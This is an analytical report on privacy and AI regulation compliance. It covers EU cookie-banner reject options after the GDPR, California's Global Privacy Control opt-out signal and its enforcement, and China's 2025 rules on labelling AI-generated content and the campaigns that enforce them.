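The banner evidence covers a much longer period, from September 2018 to September 2024. Dimova and colleagues gathered it by replaying archived web pages. They chose up to 500 popular sites in each of 30 European countries, 11,364 in all, and retrieved 25 snapshots of each, spread across the period, from HTTP Archive. When a snapshot lacked files, they looked for them in the Wayback Machine, another web archive. They then loaded each page in a browser that could reach only archived material and used an extended version of Bouhoula's software to find the banner, translate its text and identify its buttons.

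The study found a banner at every stage on 2,479 sites. In September 2018, only 73 of them (2.94%) let visitors both accept and reject. By September 2024, 760 did (30.66%). Because the sites are the same throughout, the rise cannot come from new sites with better banners replacing sites with worse ones.

Banners with an "accept" button and no way to refuse became more common until March 2019, then steadily less common. The early rise was probably because site owners knew that they needed consent but not what made it valid. *Trends in Privacy Dialog Design after the GDPR* (Warberg, Lefrere and colleagues, 2023) found a similar improvement on 911 American and European news sites during the first 18 months. More banners let visitors accept or reject tracking, and fewer nudged them towards accepting.

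Most of the growth in reject buttons came in two bursts, during 2022 and between December 2023 and September 2024. The first followed large French fines and a campaign of complaints. Dimova and colleagues could not identify a clear cause for the second. They mention guidelines that the European Data Protection Board issued in late 2023, but those cover which tracking techniques need consent, not banner design. Google's rules may have contributed. From January 2024, Google required publishers that showed its personalised ads in Europe to use a consent tool it had certified, which gave many of them a reason to revise their banners.

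The archive method misses many consent banners. When Dimova and colleagues checked 500 sites by hand, their software had detected only 53% of the banners. HTTP Archive also visits sites from the United States, where some show no banner. When the researchers visited 500 sites from both a European and an American address, the software detected 74% of the banners from the European address and 65% from the American one. These gaps make the level of compliance uncertain. They would distort the trend only if the missed banners had changed differently from the rest, and the researchers found that the missed ones came from many different suppliers. The growth from 3% to 31% is too large to be explained by moderate differences of this kind.

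### Fines and guidance

France is the best place to compare the effects of guidance and fines, because its data protection authority, the CNIL, used them at different times. The CNIL published its final recommendation on cookies in autumn 2020 and gave companies until the end of March 2021 to comply. On 31 December 2021 it fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because their banners made refusing cookies harder than accepting them. In April 2022 Google announced a new banner for the whole EU.

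Dimova and colleagues report that 16% more French sites had a reject button in March 2022 than before the fines, and that another 22% had become compliant by September. They saw no similar rise after the recommendation or after the grace period ended. The CNIL had not fined most of these sites, so their owners were apparently reacting to the fines against Google and Facebook. This agrees with Parker and Nielsen's observation that firms often learn of a duty by watching a regulator act against someone else.

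The comparison has weaknesses. Only 81 French sites had a detectable banner throughout the study, so a handful of them can move the rate by several points. Reject buttons also spread in other countries in 2022, so some of the French increase might have happened without the fines. The end of the grace period did have some effect on tracking. Johnson and colleagues, who scanned sites through a French connection, recorded the 3.6% fall in outside companies at this deadline. Site owners may have removed trackers without changing their banners, though that sample covered sites from all over Europe.

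Across 23 countries, Dimova and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between the share of banners with a reject option and the number of cookie cases brought by the national authority. The correlation with whether the authority had published guidance was stronger, at 0.62. Squaring these correlations shows that the number of cases alone could account for about 18% of the variation between countries, and guidance alone for about 38%.

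This appears to conflict with the French evidence, where fines seemed to matter and guidance did not. But the guidance measure records only whether an authority had published any, so Austria's guidance, published in 2023 near the end of the period, counts the same as the Dutch guidance from 2019. Authorities that publish guidance may also be better staffed or work in countries where people care more about privacy. Guidance and fines may depend on each other, because authorities can more easily fine a company for breaking a precise rule, and other companies can learn more from the fine if they know what the rule was.

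Individual countries do not follow the pattern closely. Denmark had the highest rate in 2024, at 61%, with 15 recorded cases and no recorded fines. Slovakia reached 43% without any recorded cases or guidance, while Spain reached almost the same level with 74 cases. Dimova and colleagues suggest that enforcement elsewhere spills over into countries such as Slovakia, which is plausible because many sites use the same suppliers and their operators read the same news.

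Vincent Toubiana, who co-wrote the study, works for the CNIL, which has an interest in showing that regulators make a difference. However, the study found no rise in reject buttons after the CNIL's own recommendation, which is an awkward result for his employer.

### Complaints and consent-management companies

Private organisations can also pressure site owners. In May 2021 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, warned more than 500 sites that it would file complaints about their banners unless they changed them. According to Dimova and colleagues, 42% of these sites had fixed their problems by August. That figure comes from noyb and probably refers to individual problems, some of them on sites that left others in place. It cannot be the share of sites that became fully compliant, because noyb went on to file 422 formal complaints.

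The response was still quick, given that noyb cannot fine anyone. It did not need investigative powers, because the violations were visible on each site's front page. It could also make regulatory attention much more likely for the sites it warned. Those sites all used OneTrust banners, so the warnings and a second round of complaints may explain why reject options on OneTrust banners became more common until the end of 2022 and then levelled off.

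Consent-management companies supply websites with ready-made cookie banners and record visitors' choices. The share of sites using one rose from 12% in 2018 to 40% in 2024. Three suppliers, OneTrust, Cookiebot and Google, held about 62% of this market, although Google's figure may include sites that use its software for other purposes. In principle, one change to a supplier's default design could improve thousands of banners at once.

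Dimova and colleagues found little sign that suppliers had used this influence. In 2024 a reject option appeared on 55% of Cookiebot banners and 49% of OneTrust banners, but on only 13% of those from a free tool called Cookies Consent and 27% of those with no identified supplier. These differences may partly arise because site owners who care about compliance choose more expensive products. Banners with and without a known supplier improved at similar times, and no major supplier moved all its customers to a compliant design. The researchers conclude that site owners made most of the changes themselves.

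The suppliers' incentives help to explain this, because their customers usually want as many visitors as possible to accept cookies. Some suppliers even sell tools for testing which banner designs get the most acceptances. Regulators have mostly pursued the site owners. Dimova and colleagues recommend making suppliers responsible for their default settings, which might help a regulator with few staff achieve more, but the study's data include no case of an authority trying this.

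### Is a reject button only a symbol?

These figures may not measure meaningful compliance. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman found that many employers responded to civil rights law by creating anti-discrimination policies and complaint procedures. Judges gradually began to treat the existence of these procedures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. She called this symbolic compliance. The legal scholar Ari Waldman has applied her argument to privacy law, where a company can point to its privacy officers, impact assessments and consent forms while it collects data much as before.

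Cookie banners fit this account in some ways. Reject buttons became ten times as common while many sites probably ignored clicks on them. Researchers may reinforce the problem. Dimova and colleagues use the reject option as their main indicator of GDPR compliance because software can detect it and most authorities agree on it, but those qualities also make it an easy symbol for a company to adopt. Their comparisons between countries and suppliers also count reject options that appear only after the visitor opens a settings page, which would not satisfy the CNIL.

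But a reject button does affect what people choose. In a field experiment with 40 participants, reported in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues found that removing the button from a banner's first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, but the effect was large, and on sites that honour refusals the button means less tracking. It also makes a site's conduct easier to test, because an investigator can press it and record what happens.

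A rough calculation suggests that substantive compliance has also improved, though much less than formal compliance. In 2024, about 31% of the sites in the fixed group let users refuse cookies. If 35% of those sites honoured the refusal, as in Bouhoula's larger sample, then about 11% of the group both offered a refusal and respected it. In 2018 that share was at most 3%, because only 3% of the group offered a refusal. The two studies used different sites, so the 11% is only an illustration, but the true 2024 share would have to be less than a third of it for there to have been no improvement.

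### The Digital Omnibus proposal

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed amendments to EU digital laws published in November 2025, would change how sites ask for consent and move much of the cookie rule into the GDPR. Sites would have to let visitors refuse with a single click and could not ask again for six months. Under a separate provision, Article 88b, people could set their preference once in their browser, which would send it to every site they visited, much as California's opt-out signal already does.

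The Commission's draft exempts media companies from the duty to obey the signal. News sites are among the heaviest users of tracking. In the sample Miller and colleagues studied, they had an average of 29 trackers, compared with 15 on other sites. The package was still a proposal in June 2026, when Dimova and colleagues endorsed a legally binding signal to reduce the differences between banners. It can become law only if the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

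With a browser signal, site owners and their suppliers would no longer design the consent question. It would also make violations harder to see, because a site that ignores the signal looks the same to a visitor as one that obeys it. Authorities that now rely on complaints about missing buttons would have to test what sites do with the data.

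## California's browser opt-out signal

California already has a browser signal, Global Privacy Control (GPC), of the kind the European Commission has proposed. In January 2021 the state's attorney general said it counts as a valid opt-out under state law. Researchers can use one laptop to test whether thousands of sites obey the signal. If easy detection were enough to make firms comply, most sites would obey GPC.

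### How the signal works

When a user turns GPC on, the browser adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to every request it sends to a website. It also sets a value that scripts on the page can read. DuckDuckGo's apps send the signal by default, Firefox and Brave have a setting for it, and Chrome and Edge users need an extension, according to a congressional research memo attached to Wyden (2026), a US senator's letter to state regulators. An older signal, Do Not Track, worked in much the same way. No law required websites to obey it, and the advertising industry largely ignored it, as Zimmeck, Pandit and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?*

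The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives GPC legal force. Unlike European law, the CCPA lets a business sell or share personal data until the person objects. The act covers companies that earn at least $25 million a year, buy, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 Californians, or make at least half their revenue from selling or sharing such data. When one of these companies receives the signal, it must stop selling that visitor's data or sharing it for advertising based on activity across sites. It may still send data to a service provider, a contractor that cannot use the data for its own business. *One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026) notes that the act also does not restrict cookies themselves, so an advertising cookie does not prove a violation.

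Most sites carry scripts from advertising companies, and a site that receives the signal has to pass the visitor's choice on to those companies, usually in a consent string, a short code that other companies' scripts can read. The advertising industry's US Privacy String has four characters, and the third records the choice. "1YNN" means the site told the visitor about the right to opt out and the visitor has not opted out, while "1YYN" means the visitor has opted out. In January 2024 the industry officially replaced this string with the longer Global Privacy Platform (GPP) String, which has separate sections for different laws. Sites with OneTrust banners also record the signal in a cookie.

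A crawler, software that visits sites automatically, can read these strings. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built one for their study, *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*. It opens a site from a Los Angeles internet address, checks for code from companies that collect or buy personal data, and notes any consent strings. It then sends the signal, reloads the page and reads the strings again. The site passes if every string it uses now records an opt-out. The crawler read the strings correctly on all 100 sites the researchers checked by hand. One pass through their 11,708 sites takes roughly four days on a 2018 laptop, at about 31 seconds a site.

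### What the crawls found

Zimmeck, Wang and colleagues ran the first large test of Global Privacy Control in August 2022. Only 54 of 464 sites with a US Privacy String (12%) opted the user out (*Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control*, 2023).

Hausladen, Zimmeck and colleagues visited their longer list of sites three times. The share that passed was 44% in December 2023, 43% in February 2024 and 45% in April 2024. The rate varied far more between strings than between dates. In April 2024, 68% of OneTrust cookies recorded the opt-out, compared with 44% of US Privacy Strings and 15% of GPP Strings with a section relevant to California.

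These rates leave out most of the sites that might be breaking the law. In December 2023 the crawler found evidence of selling or sharing data on 9,578 sites, but only 3,226 had a string it could read. The others may have ignored the signal or honoured it in a way the crawler could not detect. Hausladen and colleagues estimated from traffic figures that only 47% to 62% of the 9,578 had enough Californian visitors for the act to cover them.

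Aziz and Wilson ran a similar test on 7,896 popular sites in August 2025. With GPC on, 46.6% of the sites that used the US Privacy String set it to opt-out, as did 47.2% of those that used the GPP String. In their baseline crawl, 82.7% of advertisers received neither string. When the crawler opted out, by GPC or by other methods, most sites loaded fewer tracking pixels (invisible images used to follow visitors), but only 5% to 7% stopped loading them altogether. Setting the string correctly is therefore closer to formal compliance than to substantive compliance.

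Two other studies counted cookies instead of reading strings. In mid-2025, Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and colleagues visited 602 sites covered by the act. Their paper, *PrivAudit* (2026), found that GPC reduced tracking cookies by 55%. But 39% of the sites whose privacy policies claimed to honour the signal set just as many tracking cookies when they received it. The researchers treat this as a reason to investigate a site, not as proof that it broke the law.

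In March 2026 webXray, a company founded by a former Google privacy engineer, visited 7,634 popular sites from a home address in California, once with the signal on and once with it off. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that 55% of the sites set advertising cookies despite the signal. The audit also gives "failure rates" of 86% for Google, 69% for Meta and 50% for Microsoft. Each rate is the number of advertising cookies the company set with the signal on, divided by the number it set with the signal off, so the 86% does not mean that Google ignored the signal for 86% of users.

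All three companies dispute the findings. Google told CalMatters (2026) that webXray had misunderstood its products, and Microsoft said it needs some cookies for operational purposes. WebXray also has a commercial interest, because it sells its tool to litigators looking for privacy violations and to businesses checking their own sites, as Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* notes. This interest is a reason to be careful about treating every cookie as a breach, though not to doubt webXray's cookie counts.

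### Why the figures do not form one curve

The webXray result implies that 45% of sites set no advertising cookies after an opt-out, which happens to match the pass rate from April 2024. The two figures are not comparable, because a site with no advertising passes webXray's test, while Hausladen and colleagues counted only sites that appeared to sell or share data and had a consent string.

Much of the rise in the GPP String figures, from 15% in April 2024 to 47% in August 2025, may come from one software fault. Raptive, a company that manages advertising for other publishers' sites, had put its check for the signal in the wrong file, so the check ran too late on a new visitor's first page. Hausladen and colleagues counted all 192 Raptive sites as failures. Counting them as passes would raise the April 2024 rate to 36%. The tests also differed. Aziz and Wilson accepted an opt-out in any one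 of three sections of the string, which is more lenient, but required more fields within the national section to agree.

The US Privacy String allows the fairest comparison because the test barely changed, although the samples did. Zimmeck and colleagues used a "Do Not Sell" link to identify sites that the act covered, while Aziz and Wilson started from Google's list of the most visited American sites. Hausladen and colleagues drew partly on a directory of sites where someone had already detected code for GPC or the string, which may have raised their rate.

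A few publishers can also move the average. Hausladen and colleagues found that 41 sites owned by the publisher Lee Enterprises opted users out in February 2024 but not in December 2023 or April 2024. At least 75 Townsquare Media sites opted users out in February but not in April. Some of these changes may be random variation between page loads, but the February peak for this string does not show that hundreds of site owners changed their minds.

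### Did enforcement raise compliance?

The attorney general announced the first settlement over GPC, with the cosmetics retailer Sephora, in August 2022. *Opt-out Preference Signals (OOPS) Rulemaking Recommendations* (Kim and Grenda, 2026), written by two officials of the state's privacy agency, includes a timeline that shows no other case over the signal until July 2025. Californians voted to create the agency, now known as CalPrivacy, in 2020, but it didn't issue its first three privacy fines until 2025, according to *CalPrivacy’s 2025 annual report is a blueprint for 2026 enforcement* (Privado AI, 2026).

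Enforcement then sped up. In September 2025, California, Colorado and Connecticut jointly looked for companies that ignored the signal (Goodwin, 2025). In February 2026, Disney agreed to pay $2.75 million and to monitor its own compliance for three years (Paul, Weiss, 2026). By November, Hertz and the clothing company Filson had also settled over opt-outs (Digital Compliance Bureau, *California Opt-Out Fines*). FedEx agreed to pay nearly $3 million for sharing visitors' data with advertisers without offering an opt-out (Law360, *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking*). Lyft agreed to pay $1.8 million over a cumbersome opt-out in its app (Law360, *Calif. AG Hits Lyft With $1.8M Fine For Opt-Out 'Barrier'*).

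| Date | Enforcement | US Privacy Strings set to opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Sephora, $1.2 million | 12% |
| December 2023 | – | 39% |
| February 2024 | – | 46% |
| April 2024 | – | 44% |
| July 2025 | Healthline, $1.55 million | – |
| August 2025 | – | 47% |
| Autumn 2025 | Three-state sweep; Tractor Supply, $1.35 million | – |
| Early 2026 | Disney, $2.75 million; PlayOn Sports, $1.1 million; Ford, $0.38 million | – |
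| By November 2026 | Hertz, $1.55 million; Filson, $0.22 million; FedEx, nearly $3 million; Lyft, $1.8 million | – |

Compliance probably did rise between August 2022 and December 2023. The change of sample could explain part of the jump from 12% to 39%, but Hausladen and colleagues cite a separate study that also found more sites honouring GPC in November 2023 than a year earlier. Other companies may have learned about the duty from the Sephora settlement, as companies in France seem to have done from the fines against Google and Facebook. From January 2023, the law also stopped requiring businesses that honoured opt-out signals to display a "Do Not Sell" link, which gave them a reason to support GPC regardless of the risk of a fine.

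The compliance rate hardly changed from early 2024 to August 2025, even during the long gap between settlements. One would expect this of a duty that a company can build into its software once. But the rate levelled off at less than half of the sites tested. The later studies used different tests, so their results don't establish whether the faster enforcement of 2025 and 2026 made a difference.

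### Cheap detection, rare punishment

WebXray estimated a potential liability of $5.8 billion by multiplying the average of six California fines over opt-outs, about $1.39 million, by the 4,170 sites that had set advertising cookies despite the signal. This assumes that the state would fine every site, but those six fines took about three and a half years. If all 4,170 sites were breaking the law and were equally likely to be fined, each would have had about a 0.04% chance of a fine in a given year, and an expected penalty of about $550 a year. Six fines a year would raise that to only about $2,000.

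The odds are not equal, because regulators have mostly pursued well-known companies, and a settlement also brings legal fees and bad publicity. But the calculation explains how violations can be easy to find and still common. A crawler raises the chance that someone notices a violation, but the expected penalty rises only if a regulator then builds a case, which takes considerable work. The regulator has to show that the act covers the company and that the advertisers receiving the data were not acting as service providers. The contracts that would settle the second point are private.

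CalPrivacy has begun to add the missing capacity. According to Skadden's *CalPrivacy’s New Audits Division Launches Its First Sectoral Audit* (2026), the agency launched an Audits Division in February 2026 and announced its first audit in July. The audit will cover gig-economy platforms, and CalPrivacy will publish the findings.

Since January 2026, sites have also had to tell visitors whether they honoured the signal, which could let ordinary users detect violations. Wyden complains that businesses often show a message only when they have honoured the signal, so a visitor whose request failed sees nothing. Grigsby (2026), in *GPC Opt Out*, found many of the confirmations so confusing that he wondered whether companies had made them confusing on purpose.

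### Broken or unwilling?

A practitioner quoted by Dinzeo (2024) says instead that companies want to honour the signal but their software is broken. If so, better tools might achieve more than higher penalties.

There is good evidence for this in some cases. Raptive fixed its fault after the researchers reported it, and Penske Media corrected several sites between the first and second crawls. At each date, 10% to 12% of sites with at least one of the three main consent strings recorded the opt-out in one string but not in another, which a company would have little reason to do on purpose. OneTrust's own cookie, which it handles for its customers, had the highest pass rate, while the complicated GPP String had the lowest.

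Other failures look more like choices. Wyden's staff found that several suppliers of consent software let customers ignore GPC from visitors who seem to be outside the states that require sites to honor it. This can deprive Californians of their rights when they travel or use a VPN, but it cannot explain failures in tests run from Californian addresses. According to webXray, the tracking code that Meta gives to websites doesn't check for the signal, and two extra lines would add a check. Meta replied that GPC restricts only certain uses of data and that site operators can override it.

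A fault is also harder to distinguish from a choice than the practitioner's reply suggests, because how carefully a company tests its opt-out depends partly on what a failure would cost. If a fault stopped a site from showing advertisements, the company would lose money at once and someone would probably fix it that day, but a fault that keeps advertising data flowing costs the company nothing until an outsider notices. Hausladen and colleagues contacted every publisher they named, and only Raptive gave a substantive reply.

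Warnings may therefore correct honest mistakes with little effort, especially at companies that control many sites, which is why Hausladen and colleagues recommend that regulators start with big publishers. Companies that do not respond to a warning would need another reason to act.

CalPrivacy now proposes to change its rules. Its staff recommended in August 2026 that the regulations name GPC, require companies to report figures on opt-out signals, and clarify what happens when trackers load before a site has processed the signal. The agency's board voted in November to begin formal rulemaking (Consumer Protection Dispatch, 2026), and the agency opened the comment period on 4 December (CalPrivacy, 2026).

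A separate state law will require browser makers to offer an opt-out signal from 1 January 2027. In the 2023 study by Zimmeck and colleagues, 94% of survey participants said they would turn GPC on. If even a fraction of Chrome's users do, websites that honour the signal will lose far more advertising revenue than they do now, and a penalty large enough to make a site comply in 2025 may no longer be enough.

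## China's labels for AI-generated content

China has required labels on AI-generated content since 1 September 2025, and its internet regulator has announced a series of enforcement drives, but the regulator's figures do not show what share of AI content carries a label. Compliance is harder to check than with California's opt-out signal, where researchers send the signal from a test browser and so know how each site should respond. A video without a label may break China's rules, or it may be footage that a person filmed and that needs no label.

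### The Labelling Measures and their standard

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued the Labelling Measures with three other agencies in March 2025. The measures cover AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. The English text in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) describes two kinds of label. A visible label is a notice that people can see or hear, such as a line of text in the corner of a video. A hidden label is an entry in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with it. The entry names the service that made the content and gives the item a reference number.

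A mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on the same day. It specifies how services must write the hidden label into different file types and what the visible label must look like. For example, the visible label on an image must take up at least 5% of the image's height, as Xiong explains in *The Label Mandate*.

Four groups have separate duties under the Measures:

- AI services, such as chatbots and video generators, must put a hidden label in every file they generate. They must also add a visible label if the content could confuse or mislead the public.
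- App stores must ask whether an app generates content with AI and, if it does, check its labelling documents before listing it.
- Platforms must check what users upload. They tell viewers that a post is AI-generated if it has a hidden label, that it may be if only the user says so, and that they suspect it is if they have found other traces of AI.
- Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it.

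The Measures also forbid people to maliciously remove or fake labels, or to supply tools for doing so. A service may leave out the visible label, but not the hidden one, if a user asks it to, its user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling, and the service keeps records for at least six months.

The Measures refer to existing laws for penalties. Xiong puts the maximum fine at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), which is trivial for a large technology company. But the CAC has stronger tools. It can have app stores remove an app, and AI services must submit labelling documents when they register with the authorities.

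*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, a mid-2026 study by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL), traces the labelling duty to rules on audio and video that took effect in 2020. Rules in force since January 2023 already required both visible and hidden labels. Compliance measured from September 2025 would therefore probably not start at zero.

### AI services and app stores

Most large services responded quickly. Caixin's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reported two days after the rules took effect that DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and SenseTime had introduced measures such as watermarks and disclaimers. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) that the main services had labelled more than 150 billion items within four months, and that social media platforms had put visible notices on 220 million.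 People never post most of what they generate, such as chatbot answers, so the gap between these numbers is not evidence that platforms missed the rest. Xinhua does not say how many items needed a label, so neither number gives a compliance rate.

Services follow the rules in ways that suit their business, as OCPL shows with three products from ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin. Dramart, which makes short AI videos, offers output without a visible label and explains the user's legal duties. Dreamina, an image and video generator, labels what free users make and sells unlabeled output to subscribers. Seedance 2.0 is for overseas customers and does not have to follow the Chinese rules. It omits the visible label by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN.

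Selling label-free output can be legal under the exception for users who ask for it. But it moves the duty to label from a company that the regulator can inspect in minutes to many users whom it can't. It also gives the service a reason to make its visible labels annoying, because customers will pay to avoid them.

In April 2026 the CAC summoned the operators of three ByteDance products: Dreamina, the video editor Jianying (CapCut), and Catbox, an app for creating virtual characters. Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, reports that inspectors had found that all three failed to label AI content effectively. The failures may be unrelated to Dreamina's paid option. The findings show that some of the country's best-known AI products fell short eight months after the start date, but not whether they had complied at first.

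There is less evidence about app stores. In November 2025 the CAC had some apps taken down for poor labelling, so stores had either approved apps they should have rejected or not yet rechecked older ones. Huawei later added a special check of AI registration and labelling to its store, according to *清朗AI专项行动首阶段成果公布 2.6万余个账号被处置*, a Securities Times report on the CAC's 2026 campaign.

### Platforms and users

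Platforms added prompts and detection tools at launch, but unlabelled AI videos remained easy to find. In February 2026, a researcher from ChinaTalk, a newsletter, saw many on Rednote (Xiaohongshu), a lifestyle app. In early June, after a new campaign had started, Qian still found many on Rednote and in WeChat's video channels. These were only spot checks, so they cannot show whether the problem grew or shrank between the two dates.

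Some platforms have their own reasons to police AI content. From January to April 2026, Rednote dealt with more than a million cases of AI misconduct, including over 800,000 accounts run by AI and nearly 150,000 fake posts. OCPL argues that Rednote does more than the state requires because automated accounts threaten the human contact that attracts its users. A platform that earns money from traffic may be willing to host more AI content. In the expected-penalty model, the two kinds of platform face similar penalties but gain different amounts from breaking the rule.

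Platforms also flag human work as AI. Rednote and Weibo users complain of labels on text they wrote themselves, and some digital artists livestream their drawing to prove the work is theirs. These mistakes can make the system unfair and less effective. They give honest people a reason to look for ways around detection, which becomes less reliable as more people do this.

Many users have an incentive not to declare AI content. A person spreading a false story wants it to look real, and an illustrator may fear that buyers will value AI-assisted work less. OCPL and Xinhua both report that services for removing labels are sold openly. The number of users who declare their AI content is unknown.

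In March 2026 the CAC said that inconsistent standards across platforms had let AI-generated, staged and marketing videos go unlabelled, as Yang (2026) reports in *China's internet regulator announces new video standards*. It then ordered platforms to require users to choose a label before publishing a short video, according to MLex's *China orders mandatory AI, content labels for short videos across platforms* (2026). Platforms had until the end of May to add this step, and they had to clean up unlabelled videos, old and new, before December.

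People who film real events can choose "no label required", according to China Daily, so a user can still hide the use of AI by choosing that option. But users now have to make a false statement to break the rule, whereas before the change they could break it by doing nothing. The change will probably help more with careless users than with dishonest ones.

### The limits of detection

If a file has no hidden label and the user declares nothing, the platform has to work out whether AI made it. *AI-Generated Content Authentication Requires Cross-Border, Cross-Platform Cooperation on Content Labelling* (Li, 2026) lists four ways to do this: looking for patterns typical of AI output, comparing the file with records of generated content, reading its metadata, and reading a watermark in the content. All four have drawbacks, and regulators mostly combine the last two.

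Metadata can disappear when someone edits a file or moves it between platforms. Platforms then rely on human reviewers and classifiers, which are programs trained to tell AI content from human work. OCPL cites tests in which commercial detectors scored 91% on wholly AI-generated images but 55% on real images that AI had partly altered. Detectors trained on one generator's images can lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from a newer one. A platform that changes nothing may therefore label a smaller share of AI content each year because generators have improved.

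False alarms matter because platforms check so many posts. People in China upload more than 130 million videos a day, according to OCPL. Suppose that 5% of these are undeclared AI videos, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the human-made ones. Each day it would flag about 5.9 million AI videos, miss 650,000 and wrongly flag 6.2 million human-made videos. More than half of its labels would be wrong. Platforms could set the detector to flag only the clearest cases, but then it would miss more AI videos.

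Neither the Measures nor the standard specifies how accurate detection must be. The regulator has issued guidance on accuracy, but OCPL describes it as vague and non-binding. A platform with a poor detector may therefore formally comply.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Chinese regulators often rely on *campaign enforcement*, short, intensive drives against one kind of violation with little activity in between. The CAC's internet campaigns are called Qinglang ("clear and bright"). The police run separate campaigns, mainly against people who spread rumours.

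The first large AI campaign began in April 2025, five months before the Measures took effect. It covered face-swapping and voice-cloning as well as missing labels, according to Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals* records that the CAC acted against apps under the new rules in November. In February 2026 it took action against social media accounts. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, calls this the first major enforcement action the authorities disclosed under the rules. TechNode (2026) adds that the violations included invented incidents and impersonation of public figures.

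Two efforts then ran at the same time. One, the drive to label short videos, began as a trial at six platforms, according to MLex (2026). The results published in July in Xinhua's *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026) cover all kinds of label. The cases they describe are staged dramas, such as actors posing as struggling delivery riders.

The other was a new campaign against AI misuse, which started in April 2026. Its first phase dealt with unregistered models, weak safety checks and poor labelling. The second dealt with false information, impersonation and harm to children, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (2026), a notice from November, covers AI imitations of celebrities, some of which advertised products.

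The action against the ByteDance products was different because the CAC also penalised the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). This may worry managers more than a fine of a few thousand dollars would.

| Announced | Target | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AI misuse, before the Measures took effect | 960,000 items removed, 3,700 accounts closed, action on 3,500 AI products | Xinhua |
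| November 2025 | Apps with poor AI labelling | Warnings, orders to correct, removals from app stores | Digital Policy Alert |
| February 2026 | Unlabelled AI content | 543,000 items removed, 13,421 accounts penalised | TechNode |
| March 2026 | One-month trial of short-video labels | 37,000 videos removed, 3,400 accounts suspended, 600,000 videos labelled | MLex |
| April 2026 | Three ByteDance products | Inquiries, orders to correct, warnings | Xinhua |
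| 6 July 2026 | AI misuse, first phase | 6 million items removed, action on 26,000 accounts and 14,000 AI products | Securities Times |
| 10 July 2026 | Short-video labels of all kinds | 241,000 videos removed, action on 21,000 accounts, 1.275 million labels corrected or added | Xinhua |
| September 2026 | AI misuse, second phase | 5.61 million items removed, action on 49,000 accounts and 2,400 sites and apps | Xinhua |
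| November 2026 | AI impersonation of public figures | 47,000 items removed, action on 3,961 accounts | Cyberspace Administration of China |

From February 2026 the CAC rarely went more than two months without an announcement, so the quiet periods typical of campaign enforcement were short. But the target kept changing: app developers, for instance, saw action against poorly labelled apps in November 2025 and April 2026, then a campaign phase from July that mostly concerned other violations.

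### Why removals are not a compliance rate

In the 2025 campaign, the authorities removed 960,000 items in about two months, or roughly 16,000 a day. With 130 million videos uploaded daily, that is about one item removed for every 8,000 videos uploaded. OCPL uses this comparison to show how little a campaign can reach, and it is persuasive on that point, but it does not measure how many people were breaking the labelling rules.

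Both totals include more than AI content that needed a label. The 960,000 items include many kinds of harmful content, some of which would have been illegal even with a label. The 130 million uploads include videos made without AI. The campaign also ended before the Measures took effect, so it could not have tested compliance with them.

Later totals are also hard to interpret. The first phase of the 2026 campaign removed six times as many items as the 2025 campaign, which lasted about as long. Violations may have increased, or the CAC may have searched harder or for more kinds of content. There was also far more AI content to find. Xinhua reports that people made more than 2 billion AI audio and video clips in 2025, 14 times as many as in 2024.

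Different authorities also seem to count different things. Xiong reports that Zhejiang province alone intercepted more than 25 million items during the 2025 campaign, about 26 times the national number of removals. In May 2026 the CAC announced penalties for 98,000 accounts, but *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing* (Li, 2026) shows that most of these cases involved unsourced news. Missing AI labels were only one of the other grounds.

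Platforms corrected or added 1.275 million labels in the two months to July 2026. This figure is more informative, because each of those videos had a missing or wrong label. But it also covers older videos and content made without AI, such as staged scenes. A high number could mean that users often ignored the rule or that platforms had become better at catching violations.

### Do campaigns keep violations tolerable?

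The legal scholar Benjamin van Rooij found that earlier Chinese campaigns against pollution and illegal land use could push reluctant local officials to enforce the law, but that the improvement often faded once the pressure ended. The CAC similarly depends on provincial offices and platforms to do most of the work. A campaign gives them a deadline and results to report. It also rewards them for removing large numbers of items, the kind of target the OECD advises inspectorates against.

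OCPL is more favourable to campaigns. Perfect labelling is probably impossible, so a realistic regulator would try to keep AI deception low enough that people keep trusting what they see. The regulator can tolerate some violations, step in when they become too common and occasionally remind people that it is watching. It can also adjust to new AI models faster than a fixed detection standard could. Sherman's finding that deterrence can outlast a police crackdown lends this some support.

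The CAC has not said what level of violation it would tolerate, so nobody can check whether its campaigns keep violations within that level. Qian easily found unlabelled videos during a campaign. Sherman also wanted crackdowns to be unpredictable, but both large AI campaigns began in April, and the CAC announced the targets of the second phase in advance.

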